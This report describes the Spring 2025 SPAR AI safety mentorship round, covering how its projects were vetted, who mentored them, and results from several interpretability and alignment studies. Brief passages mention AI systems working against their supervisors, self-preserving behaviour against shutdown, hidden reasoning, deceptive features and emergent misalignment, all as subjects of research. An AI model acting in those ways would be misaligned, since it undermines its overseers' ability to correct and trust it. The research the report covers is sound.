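# The Spring 2025 project list of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)

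## What was SPAR, and how was its Spring 2025 project list put together?

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a remote, part-time program in which volunteers spend about three months on research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). A mentor proposes each project, chooses the mentees who join it and supervises their work. SPAR expects most mentees to be new to research. The Spring 2025 round ran from 10 February to 17 May. SPAR advertised 46 projects for it, on subjects ranging from the internal workings of small neural networks to the state of AI development in China.

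"Alignment", in the program's name, means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many of the technical projects concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Some are interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. For example, "Do LLMs need LayerNorm?" is about one standard component of such networks. Other projects build evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as a benchmark of whether AI agents collude when they bargain.

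### From a student group to Kairos

SPAR began in Spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) borrowed the name and much of the material of the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, which a Stanford student group had run. BASIS (2023) reports that 12 researchers submitted proposals and 96 people applied, 34 of them from UC Berkeley. The mentors accepted 38. The organisers had started planning only about a month before the semester and had no funding, so they could not immediately reimburse teams' computing costs. Two of those first mentors, Kellin Pelrine and Walter Laurito, led projects again in Spring 2025.

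Much of the later program was already in place. Mentors picked their own participants, often after interviews. BASIS wanted a lower bar for mentors than MATS had, a research program whose mentors were mostly well-established alignment researchers. It thought a graduate student with a good idea and the time to guide a team could mentor well enough. The organisers left projects alone during the semester, and afterwards regretted that this had made it harder to notice which ones were going off track. A year later, SPAR required teams to submit a midterm and a final report, according to the calendar in its *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2024).

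In autumn 2023, student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR together and opened it to students around the world. They took applications in two waves because, according to SPAR, Stanford uses quarters and the other two universities use semesters. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett counted 18 projects in the first wave, most of them alignment research, and asked for more proposals in governance and engineering.

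The universities' role then shrank. Lauren M (2024) wrote in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* that a small team outside the university groups now ran SPAR and that the program was expanding beyond students. Open Philanthropy's undated grant notice, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, lists one grant of $189,350. In October 2024, *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) announced a new organisation for people early in their AI safety careers. Kairos took over SPAR, described in the post as "now on its fifth iteration", and a program that supports the organisers of university groups. Spring 2025 was the first SPAR round that Kairos ran.

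### From a proposal to a team

The list began with a call for mentors. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) was published on 5 November 2024, with a deadline of 25 November. The call was open to graduate students, academics, full-time and independent researchers, and people with earlier full-time research experience. Each applicant wrote a proposal describing the project and committing to a certain level of involvement. On the same form, applicants could request compute funding, money for the computing power that experiments need. They could submit several proposals or team up on one.

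SPAR then checked the submissions. It promised applicants that it would "vet mentors and projects" and told mentors what it would look for. The most important criterion was that the topic address catastrophic risks from AI, roughly those that could do harm on a very large scale. Mentors could choose to address these risks through technical work, security, policy, or strategy, which included forecasting and communications. SPAR gave fairly modest examples, including a review of risk-assessment techniques, a filter for LLM outputs, and a replication of somebody else's safety paper.

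The rest of the check concerned the mentor, and here seniority mattered:

- Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty members and technical staff at AI labs could propose any AI safety project.
- Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to stay close to their existing research.
- Everyone else needed clear credentials for leading the particular project, and SPAR would consider undergraduates only in exceptional cases.

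SPAR also said that how rigorous a proposal had to be depended on the mentor's experience. An established researcher could therefore choose almost any subject, while a first-year doctoral student had less freedom.

In the spring of 2024, about seven months before the call for Spring 2025 mentors, SPAR told mentors for its summer round that it expected to host and promote every proposal it received, and that they did not need to apply. The organisers would write privately to anyone whose project did not meet the guidelines, which already required a topic that addressed catastrophic risk. The minimum commitment for mentors was one hour a week, lower than in the Spring 2025 round. For Spring 2025, mentors had to apply and SPAR vetted them. It is hard to tell how strict this vetting was in practice, because SPAR's calls for the round do not include a count of rejected proposals.

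Mentee applications opened on 15 December and closed on 8 January. SPAR advertised the 46 projects together, and applicants could name several in a single application. Applicants needed a technical or policy background, and some projects also called for specific skills, such as experience with a particular machine-learning tool. Many mentors read applications as they arrived, so SPAR urged people to apply early.

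Mentors chose their own mentees. SPAR sent each mentor a table of their applicants early in the application period, and mentors could start interviewing immediately. By default, they also sent out their own acceptances and rejections. SPAR allowed teams of a single mentee and set no upper limit, though it advised mentors not to take on more people than they could properly supervise. A proposal was not binding until the mentor accepted a mentee, so a mentor who liked none of the applicants could reject them all and cancel the project.

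So the December list showed the projects on offer, and whether each one went ahead depended partly on who applied. In the next round, Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The Spring 2025 round was much smaller, and its applications may have been spread differently across projects.

### Hours, money and reports

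The volunteers worked part-time. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, the home page for the round, lists 5 to 20 hours a week for mentees and 2 to 10 for mentors, though agucova's call put the upper figure for mentors at 12, and SPAR elsewhere told mentees to expect "4 to 20+". Over the round's fourteen weeks, the home page's range comes to 70 to 280 hours per mentee, or about two to seven weeks of full-time work. That is not long for original research, particularly for people doing it for the first time. Teams could continue after May, and SPAR said that this was common.

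Mentors and mentees were unpaid. SPAR promoted the projects, handled administration, and covered computing costs for some of them. In return it wanted "legible outputs", so it required a midterm and a final report. The poster session at the end was optional. SPAR also expected weekly team meetings and regular check-ins between mentor and mentees, and left the rest to the mentor. Mentees could join more than one project, but an organiser would contact anyone whose commitments totalled more than 30 hours a week.

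### Whose priorities the list reflects

SPAR required projects to address catastrophic risk and to have a mentor qualified to lead them, and it published the ones it accepted. No one ranked problems by importance and assigned them. The mix of subjects therefore depended on who answered the call in November 2024, what they were already working on, and which of their ideas would fit into three months of part-time work by newcomers. Because the list reflects what a few dozen mentors wanted to do, a topic with many projects was not necessarily one that SPAR, or the AI safety field, considered more urgent than a topic with few. For example, Stefan Heimersheim mentored three of the projects presented at the end of the round, all about the internals of neural networks, and interpretability would have looked a little less prominent if he had not taken part.

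The list does not necessarily reflect the priorities of the mentors' employers. SPAR noted beside its gallery of Spring 2024 projects that an advisor's affiliation with an institution did not make the project that institution's.

The organisers have some influence on the mix, because they decide whom to approach and what to ask for. An early example is Sett's request for governance proposals in 2023. When SPAR (2025) opened applications for the Fall 2025 round, it said that it had substantially raised the share of policy projects, to more than 30 out of about 80. It did not say whether it had recruited more policy researchers, chosen differently among the proposals, or simply received more policy proposals. There is no comparable statement of intent for Spring 2025.

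The number of projects on a SPAR list also seems to follow the supply of mentors. It rose from 46 in Spring 2025 to more than 80 that autumn and then, according to Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) in *SPAR Spring 2026*, to more than 130 in Spring 2026. The seniority rules on the Spring 2026 mentor page, *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, are almost word for word those of a year before. SPAR had by then added biosecurity as a subject, but this accounted for only 11 projects. The list most likely grew because many more qualified people offered to mentor, though SPAR could also have become more lenient without rewriting its rules. The program has kept growing since. Kairos (2026) reported that SPAR had quintupled in size since the takeover and had drawn 6,000 applications for its latest round, for which it expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

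### How many projects there were

SPAR's published project counts for Spring 2025 differ slightly. Its call for mentees offered 46 projects. The round closed on 11 May 2025 with Demo Day, an online event with posters, short talks and a career fair. SPAR (2025) gave the number of projects as "45+" in the summary of its Demo Day notice and "40+" further down. The event page (SPAR, 2025) also has "40+" in its introduction. Its roster of projects, which names their mentors and mentees, has 43 entries.

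SPAR offered 46 projects to applicants in December, and 43 appear on the roster from May. "40+" fits both figures, while "45+" fits only the first. SPAR did not explain the difference in any of these notices. Mentors were free to cancel, but there is no record of whether three of them did, and projects could also have merged, split or changed their names, so it is safest to keep the two counts separate.

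The Demo Day roster is the main evidence for the round's titles and people, but it gives only a title and some names for each project. The list SPAR published for Spring 2026 was more detailed, with a short description of each project, the mentor's affiliation and topic tags. A few of the roster's titles are very broad. Two entries begin with the word "Various" and cover several pieces of work under one mentor, so the 43 entries do not correspond to 43 separate studies.

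### SPAR's claim about publications

On its website for the Spring 2026 round, *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*, SPAR told prospective mentees that "Most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors." A preprint is a paper made public before peer review. SPAR was recruiting when it wrote this, and it was describing the program in general, without figures for any one round. SPAR had said earlier, on its Demo Day page, that Spring 2025 projects had already won hackathons and been accepted at leading machine-learning conferences "such as NeurIPS and ICML", but it did not name the projects.

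The claim can be tested against the Spring 2025 round. If "most" means more than half, at least 22 of the 43 projects on the roster should have a paper or preprint with a mentee among its authors. SPAR required teams to write a final report but had no rule about publishing it, so that requirement does not help test the claim. The easiest outputs to find are credited ones, meaning public papers, reports or posts that name SPAR as the program behind the work. Some teams will have published without mentioning SPAR, particularly if they finished long after May 2025, so a count of credited outputs gives a minimum. The count also includes reports and blog posts, which SPAR's claim does not cover.

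## What did the projects set out to study, and who worked on them?

SPAR listed the 43 Demo Day projects alphabetically, without subject headings. The six groups in the table below are based only on the project titles and are not SPAR's own. A "mentee place" means one person on one team, so someone who joined two teams counts twice.

| Group | Projects | Mentee places | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
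| Interpretability, including anomaly detection and model comparison | 17 | 55 | "Toy model of computation in superposition"; "Mechanistic Anomaly Detection"; "Mech Interp for Robots" |
| Evaluations, risky behaviour and public demonstrations | 11 | 38 | "Robust Evaluation Framework for LLM Unlearning"; "Concrete Demos of AI Risks" |
| Alignment methods, including groups of agents | 6 | 43 | "Gradient routing: theory and practice"; "Using RL to train shutdownable agents" |
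| Policy, economics and funding | 4 | 29 | "Reviewing the State of Chinese Frontier AI Development"; "Funding priorities for AI safety & governance" |
| Hardware security | 3 | 10 | "Can you perform trusted computations on untrusted compute hardware?"; a project on the cost of attacking AI chips |
| Theory of strategic conflict | 2 | 3 | "Deconfusing commitment races"; "Nonstrategic downstream proxies" |

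Interpretability has the largest share of both projects (40%) and places (31%), though its lead is smaller in places. Policy has 9% of the projects but 16% of the places, because a single policy team had 17 mentees.

Some of these placements are debatable. "Understanding and verifying the autoregressive conditioning hypothesis" is under alignment methods, but its title suggests a study of how language models use preceding text, which would fit about as well under interpretability. The unlearning project could count as an alignment method. "Benchmarking Language Agent Collusion in Bargaining Tasks" is an evaluation but could also go with the work on groups of agents, and "Alignment and Economics" might belong under policy. "Near Zero-knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior" would be interpretability if the detector used the model's internals, which is unclear from the title. Interpretability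 would remain the largest group after most of these kinds of changes. If anomaly detection and model comparison moved to evaluations, it would still lead by 15 to 13.

### What the teams wanted to find out

The titles are the main source of information about what the teams set out to study. Ten of the mentors also offered projects in Spring 2026, and SPAR's short descriptions of those projects show how some of these mentors explain the same or related subjects.

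**Interpretability.** Nobody designs a neural network's internal computations by hand, so even its developers cannot look up why it gave an answer. Several teams studied very small networks, where explanations are easier to check. The term "superposition" in one of the titles means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two teams worked with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate these overlapping concepts. Walter Laurito's team developed probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept in a model's internal activity.

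Other interpretability projects were closer to practical monitoring. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect when a model reaches a normal-looking answer through an abnormal internal process. Shashwat Goel's team looked for differences in models after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The usual safety argument for all this work is that a model's answers may not reveal what produced them. Yuxiao Li, whose Spring 2025 team combined two kinds of autoencoder, proposed in Spring 2026 to probe "deceptive" features in compressed networks. Most of the Spring 2025 titles are more basic, and getting from the need for LayerNorm to a test for deception, for example, would take several further steps.

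**Alignment methods.** These projects aimed to change how a system behaves, or to understand what good behaviour means for many systems at once. Gradient routing is a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Elliott Thornley's project used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train agents that people can shut down. In 2026, Thornley and a co-mentor proposed a benchmark to test whether LLMs remain "shutdownable", including in cases of self-preserving behaviour. "Systemic Alignment" and "Value Alignment in Collective Intelligence Systems" appear to be about groups of AI systems, which can produce bad results together even if each system does what its own user wants.

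The teams working on evaluations, risky behaviour and demonstrations tested models or examined how good existing tests are. SKATE had models challenge one another and ranked them with Elo ratings, as in chess. The unlearning project studied how to test whether a model has lost knowledge that its developers tried to remove. Another project studied AI control, which means keeping a system safe to use even if it works against its supervisors, and another studied hidden reasoning in AI agents.

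Samuel Brown, who mentored SKATE and a second evaluation project, explained the motive for such tests in 2026: LLM agents combine "impressive feats" with "surprising weaknesses", so a score on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another. Brown wanted to map those strengths and weaknesses to predict how agents would do in fields such as software engineering. Unlike the rest of the group, "Concrete Demos of AI Risks" aimed to show people a risk, which a demonstration can do without measuring how common the behaviour is.

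**Hardware security.** The three teams studied whether people can trust computations on hardware they do not control, how much it would cost to defeat a chip's protections, and what information a chip might leak. One reason to study this is that attackers could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Aaron Scher, who led the review of Chinese AI in Spring 2025 and proposed a chip-security project a year later, gives another reason. Many plans for international AI agreements depend on checking how countries use their chips, and he says people who work on these plans often assume that current chips are too insecure for such checks. His project was to test that assumption.

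**Policy, economics and funding.** Deric Cheng and Justin Bullock ran two of the four projects. One was on "soft nationalization", meaning ways the US government might control AI labs. The other was a survey of economic risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Joe O'Brien's team considered what funders of AI safety and governance should pay for. Scher's team reviewed how advanced China's leading developers were. In Spring 2026 Scher offered four projects on, or closely related to, monitoring chips and verifying agreements. The review of China would be useful to anyone negotiating such an agreement, though Scher may have had other reasons for it.

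**Theory of strategic conflict.** A commitment race can start when each side in a negotiation gains by being the first to bind itself to a demand. Both sides then have a reason to commit before thinking carefully, and incompatible demands may lead to a conflict that neither wanted. The word "Deconfusing" in one project's title suggests that the team wanted to clarify the idea before looking for solutions. The title "Nonstrategic downstream proxies" is too short to show exactly what the other team studied. That project is in this group mainly because James Faville mentored both.

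### The mentors

The roster lists 41 mentors. In its Demo Day notice, SPAR said that some were independent researchers and others came from organisations including Redwood Research (best known for work on AI control), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the interpretability company Goodfire and the think tank Convergence Analysis. The notice did not give each mentor's affiliation.

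SPAR printed mentors' affiliations a year later, including those of the ten who returned. Four of them (Brown, Li, Diogo Cruz and Rick Goldstein) were listed as independent. Scher was at MIRI, Thornley at MIT, Andy Liu at Carnegie Mellon University and Andy Arditi at Northeastern University. Rohan Subramani listed the University of Toronto and the research group Aether. Gabriel Kulp listed RAND and Oregon State University, with a note that RAND did not endorse the project. Some may have changed jobs since Spring 2025.

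Six people mentored more than one project. Stefan Heimersheim had three, and Faville, Brown, Cheng, Bullock and Jonathan Happel had two each, with Cheng and Bullock sharing theirs. The small groups depended most on these mentors. Happel mentored two of the three hardware projects, and Cheng and Bullock mentored two of the four policy projects. Faville mentored both theory projects, without which the round would have had none on strategic conflict. The 17 interpretability projects had 16 different mentors, so that group would have been large even without Heimersheim.

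SPAR advertised the round as covering "AI safety, policy, and strategy". Only six of the 43 projects are about policy or strategic theory, judging by their titles.

### Team sizes

The median team had three mentees, and 38 of the 43 teams had five or fewer. Six mentees worked alone with their mentors. The largest teams were "Information Safety" with seven mentees, the survey of economic risks with 17, and "Value Alignment in Collective Intelligence Systems" with 24. The top two accounted for 41 of the 178 mentee places, nearly a quarter.

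People on different teams probably had different experiences of the program. The team of 24 had two mentors, and the most time SPAR listed on its home page was 10 hours a week per mentor. Even at that maximum, the two could have spent only 50 minutes a week on each mentee, if they divided their time evenly and did nothing else for the project. A lone mentee could have had several hours. Large teams can work well when the task splits into parts, as a survey of economic risks presumably does, but the roster does not show how any team divided its work.

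There are 165 different names across the 178 places, which is consistent with the "more than 160 researchers" in SPAR's Demo Day notice. Twelve names appear on more than one team. Luc Chartier is listed on three, two about hardware and one about how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

### How later rounds differed

In the next round, Fall 2025, the projects shifted toward policy, as already described. The number of projects nearly doubled, but the expected number of mentees grew much less, to more than 200 (SPAR, 2025). Unless SPAR's estimate was cautious, it was planning for smaller teams.

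SPAR's project page lists 137 projects for Spring 2026. Covarrubias and Topaz put the increase over Fall 2025 at about 50%, which implies that the autumn round had about 90. Their breakdown by area has about 45 projects on policy and governance, 21 on security and 18 on mechanistic interpretability. Their categories overlap, since the figures for all areas add up to 166, and do not match the six groups used here for Spring 2025, but the change between the two springs is too large for these differences to explain. Policy grew from about a tenth of the projects to about a third. The number of interpretability projects barely changed, going from 17 out of 43 to 18 out of 137. Six more projects on the Spring 2026 page have the tag "developmental interpretability", but including them raises the share only to about 18%.

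Besides the biosecurity projects, Covarrubias and Topaz counted six on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. No title on the Spring 2025 roster mentions AI welfare or biology. SPAR also named more prominent employers for its mentors, including Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, none of which it had mentioned in the Spring 2025 Demo Day notice.

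A few mentors still had a large effect on the mix. Charles Martinet offered six of the Spring 2026 projects, all on governance, more than there were in the whole Spring 2025 policy group.

SPAR has run at least one round since. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a call for Fall 2026 mentors under the headings of AI safety, policy and biosecurity, with a deadline of 17 July 2026. Kairos reported that applications had more than doubled in six months and that many of the additional ones seemed lower in quality. Neither broke down the projects by subject.

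In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg looked at SPAR's project lists in December 2026, along with those of three similar programs, and described fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". That description reasonably fits one mentor's proposal, but a whole SPAR round is harder to treat as the field's bet, because adding or removing two mentors could double or halve the policy group.

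### Where people went next

Five names from the Spring 2025 mentee roster appear among the mentors for Spring 2026, a round that began about nine months after Demo Day:

- Ariana Azarbal worked on gradient routing as a mentee, and then co-mentored a project on another training technique, meant to stop models exploiting flaws in how trainers score them.
- Juan Vazquez went from the collusion benchmark to a test of whether deliberation among several AI agents makes them behave more ethically.
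- Xavier Poncini, who had been on Heimersheim's team trying to simplify a toy language model, offered an interpretability project at the research organisation Simplex.
- Joël Christoph and Michał Kubiak both came from the 17-person team on economic risks. Christoph proposed a study of tradable permits for computing power, and Kubiak co-mentored work on AI and geopolitical conflict.

All five stayed fairly close to their work as mentees. They are only 3% of the 165 names, but becoming a SPAR mentor is a narrow measure of success, and many people will have continued in research elsewhere. Mentors also had to pass SPAR's checks, and some of the five may have had enough experience to pass them before they joined as mentees.

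Ten of the original 41 mentors returned in Spring 2026 and offered 16 of that round's 137 projects. Some kept the same subject, as Kulp did with leaks from chips. Others changed subjects. Liu went from collusion to the written specifications that developers use to steer a model's values, and Goldstein went from robots to single-layer networks.

*Research program for AI risks*, SPAR's website for prospective applicants, has testimonials from four Spring 2025 mentees. Greta, from the project on detecting undesired behaviour, was offered an AI safety job at Google during the program and thought SPAR had helped. Harry, the only mentee on the shutdown project, called the program a "foot in the door". Noah, from the 17-person team, praised a mentor for being closely involved and available for one-to-one meetings. SPAR chose these four testimonials, out of 165 mentees, to attract applicants, so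 they don't show what the typical mentee experienced.

Kairos has looked for career outcomes more systematically. It used an AI agent to search for past participants in full-time AI safety jobs, checked each match by hand, and found around 80 people. It called the estimate conservative and believed its programs deserved much of the credit, but acknowledged that it is hard to know what people would have done otherwise. The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programs, and Kairos did not say how many had been in the Spring 2025 round.

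## What did the projects on model internals and alignment methods find?

Five of the 23 projects in these two groups can be matched to public work. One team showed that GPT-2 performs almost as well without LayerNorm, a component found in nearly all large language models. Two other teams found that promising ideas about networks' internals did not work as hoped. A fourth compared ways to prevent a model from learning unwanted behavior during training.

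### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer of the network reads this vector and adds something to it. LayerNorm rescales the vector before the layer reads it:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is the vector, μ is the mean of its entries and σ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The learned numbers γ and β scale and shift each entry. Developers use LayerNorm because it keeps training stable.

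Researchers who want to explain a model can easily fold this formula's subtraction, scaling and shifting into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division is harder to handle because σ depends on the whole vector, and therefore on everything that earlier layers added. If one component adds 2 to an entry, that contribution reaches the next layer as 0.5 when σ is 4, but as 0.25 when an unrelated component has raised σ to 8. So each component's effect depends on what all the others did with the same text. Researchers usually treat σ as constant, which gives approximate answers.

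Before the SPAR round began, Stefan Heimersheim had removed the division from every LayerNorm in the smallest GPT-2 while training it on 500 million more tokens (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, 2024). The model's prediction loss ended up 0.05 worse, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by half a percentage point. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

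The method replaces the standard deviation σ with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text at the moment of removal. With σ fixed, the whole step is linear apart from a constant shift, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Replacing every σ at once broke the model beyond repair, so the team removed one LayerNorm at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, they began with the LayerNorms before the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, starting with the first layer at step 20 and moving up a layer every two steps. They then removed the LayerNorms before attention, which moves information between tokens. They removed the last LayerNorm, just before the output, at step 104 and continued training to step 300. The loss tended to jump after a removal and then recover. To steady the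 process, the team added a penalty for tokens whose standard deviations differed from the average. An earlier version without this penalty worked on the small model but failed on larger ones.

The table gives the cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText pages kept out of training. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For a fair comparison, the team fine-tuned a second copy of each model, with LayerNorm in place, for the same number of steps. The last column gives the gap on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied text collection, where the original models did best.

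| GPT-2 size | Fine-tuning tokens | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | Gap to fine-tuned copy | Gap to original on filtered Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 157 million | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 259 million | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Large | 310 million | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
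| XL | 413 million | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A gap of 0.025 means the model gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability on average, and a gap of 0.096 means about 9% less. The models without LayerNorm beat the originals on OpenWebText only because they had extra training on that kind of text. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the copies with LayerNorm, so LayerNorm seems to give a small, lasting benefit.

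GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as much data. Baroni and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could work on larger models, but four models with hand-tuned schedules are weak evidence for that. The computing time for a successful run also rose faster than the amount of data, from 1.5 to 26 GPU-hours. Some runs failed because the loss rose sharply and never came back down.

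On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 samples caused this, and the median loss was nearly normal. The three samples contained characters such as tabs and page breaks in combinations missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on a single token reached as much as 5 million. The filter removed samples of this kind, so the small gaps in the table apply only to fairly ordinary text.

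### What the LayerNorm-free models explained

The team used the new models to test an earlier theory about "confidence neurons". These neurons in GPT-2's last layer have little effect on which token the model ranks first, but they affect how much probability it gives that token. According to the theory, they work through the final LayerNorm. A confidence neuron makes the vector larger in a direction that has no direct effect on the output. This raises σ, so dividing by σ shrinks the scores of all possible next tokens and makes their probabilities more even. If the theory is right, the neurons should have no effect when σ is fixed.

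The team found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average over 1,000 passages of text, which removes its contribution to any particular passage. The loss rose in the original model but did not change in the model without LayerNorm, as the theory predicts. The loss rose much less in the fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm than in the original, so fine-tuning probably accounts for some of the difference.

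All the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which means the model spread its probability less widely over possible next tokens. The team suspected that losing the confidence neurons was only part of the reason.

Removing LayerNorm improved one interpretability method but not another. Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. In the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates for attention heads were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be mathematically. Attribution patching quickly estimates the effect of copying some of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of this method's errors, but on 480 test prompts it was no more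 accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible, and they would be harder to remove.

SPAR shares credit for this work with MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), a similar program run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The MARS participants, Joachim Schaeffer and Marat Subkhankulov, wrote the fine-tuning code and scaled up the removal, so the main loss results came mostly from their work. SPAR's mentees, Luca Baroni and Galvin Khara, ran the interpretability experiments, including the one on confidence neurons.

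The work appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop under its original title, *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and then as a poster at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The main claim had also become more cautious. In the 2025 abstract, Baroni, Khara and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", but in the ICLR abstract they conclude only that it is "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models". The new wording fits the evidence better, since even GPT-2 XL is very small by current standards. In their conference slides, they list as open questions whether LayerNorm can be removed from larger models and what causes the overconfidence and the unstable training.

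Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes the GPT-2 work as the closest to its own method, which phases out normalization in all layers simultaneously instead of one layer at a time. The method keeps the final normalization by default, to hold the vectors at a steady scale, but can remove that too with an extra training penalty.

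### A toy model that did not compute in superposition

Heimersheim's project with Sara Molas Medina, also shared with MARS and credited to SPAR Spring 2025, was about superposition, in which a network represents each concept with its own direction but the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. In computation in superposition, the network also calculates more separate nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Researchers want small examples of this to work out the mechanism and test their methods against a known answer.

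A toy model from earlier in 2025, called compressed computation, looked like such an example. It had 50 neurons and had to compute 100 ReLU functions, each of which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network that computed half of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of about 0.083 per function. The trained network's error was about 0.06, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

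*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a quirk in the setup. The model placed its 100 inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the others. As a result, the neurons were being trained on a slightly different task:

target for input i = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

The matrix M describes how the inputs mix. The team separated the two terms and varied the size of M. For small values of M, the trained network's advantage grew with more mixing, and it disappeared with no mixing. To check whether the mixing had only helped the network learn, the team trained a network with it and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the simple half-and-half solution.

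The neurons' directions also lined up mostly with the 50 strongest directions of the matrix. The team built a network from the matrix alone, without training, and it did better than the half-and-half solution but not as well as the trained network. The team could not fully explain how the trained network worked, which is why the title includes the word "probably".

The result is negative for this toy model, but does not rule out computation in superposition elsewhere. A later version without the leak does seem to compute in superposition. It was trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which punishes large errors more heavily. Dropping half of the 100 functions was therefore no longer a good strategy, and the model learned all of them about equally well.

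### Adding noise to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate overlapping concepts in a model's internal activity. It converts that activity into a much longer list of features, sets most of them to zero, and reconstructs the original activity from the rest. If it works well, each remaining feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The common "Top-K" version keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

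Yuxiao Li's team set out to combine this design with a variational autoencoder, which represents each feature as a range of likely values and draws one at random. The team hoped the noise would blur tiny distinctions and push the autoencoder towards more general features. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) tested this on a one-layer language model, using an autoencoder with 2,048 features that kept 256 at a time. Zachary Baker was a mentee on the team, and the paper's code repository has SPAR in its name, so the link to the project is strong even without a formal credit.

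Existing code for these autoencoders fixes the amount of noise and draws no random values. With that setting, the extra term in the training objective reduces to ½‖μ‖², where μ is the list of feature strengths. This is a penalty on large strengths that anyone could add to an ordinary Top-K autoencoder. Baker and Li trained each version 13 times and found that, after matching five small implementation details, the two kinds of autoencoder performed the same to within measurement error. Before that, the details alone had produced large differences, so a comparison that ignored them could easily have wrongly credited the variational method.

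The ordinary autoencoder reproduced 90% of the variation in the model's activity, while the best version with real random sampling and the variational penalty reproduced 33%. Removing the penalty raised this only to 35%, so the sampling noise caused nearly all of the drop.

This happened because the autoencoder added noise before it chose the strongest features. The noise was at least 80 times as large as the typical gap between the weakest feature it kept and the strongest it dropped. When Baker and Li processed the same token twice, the two sets of chosen features had an overlap score of 0.109, where 1 means identical sets and random choice would give 0.067. The autoencoder as built therefore could not give a stable description of what the network was representing. A softer selection rule also failed, in a different way. These results are for one tiny model, and a design that added noise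 after the selection might do better.

A fourth interpretability project, "Geometry of spatial world models", probably led to a paper within weeks of Demo Day. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for objects' positions in Llama 3.2's internal activity, then altered that activity to check whether the model used the information. They concluded that the model represents space linearly, roughly meaning that a change in an object's position corresponds to a shift in that activity in a consistent direction. SPAR's roster lists two of the paper's four authors, Christian Moya and Tenghai Long, on the project's team. The mentor, Matthieu Moullec, is not an author under that name, so this match is less certain than the others.

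### Teaching a skill without the bad habits

Alex Cloud's project was called "Gradient routing: theory and practice". A training program uses gradients to adjust each of a network's weights after an example. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. If dangerous knowledge ends up in one part of the network, developers can delete that part.

The team's credited output was about a related problem and did not test gradient routing. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied "selective generalization", which is how to train a model on useful data without it also learning bad behaviour that spreads to other subjects. The risk comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They compared seven ways of using a small set of examples of good behaviour, less than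 a quarter the size of the training data, to prevent this.

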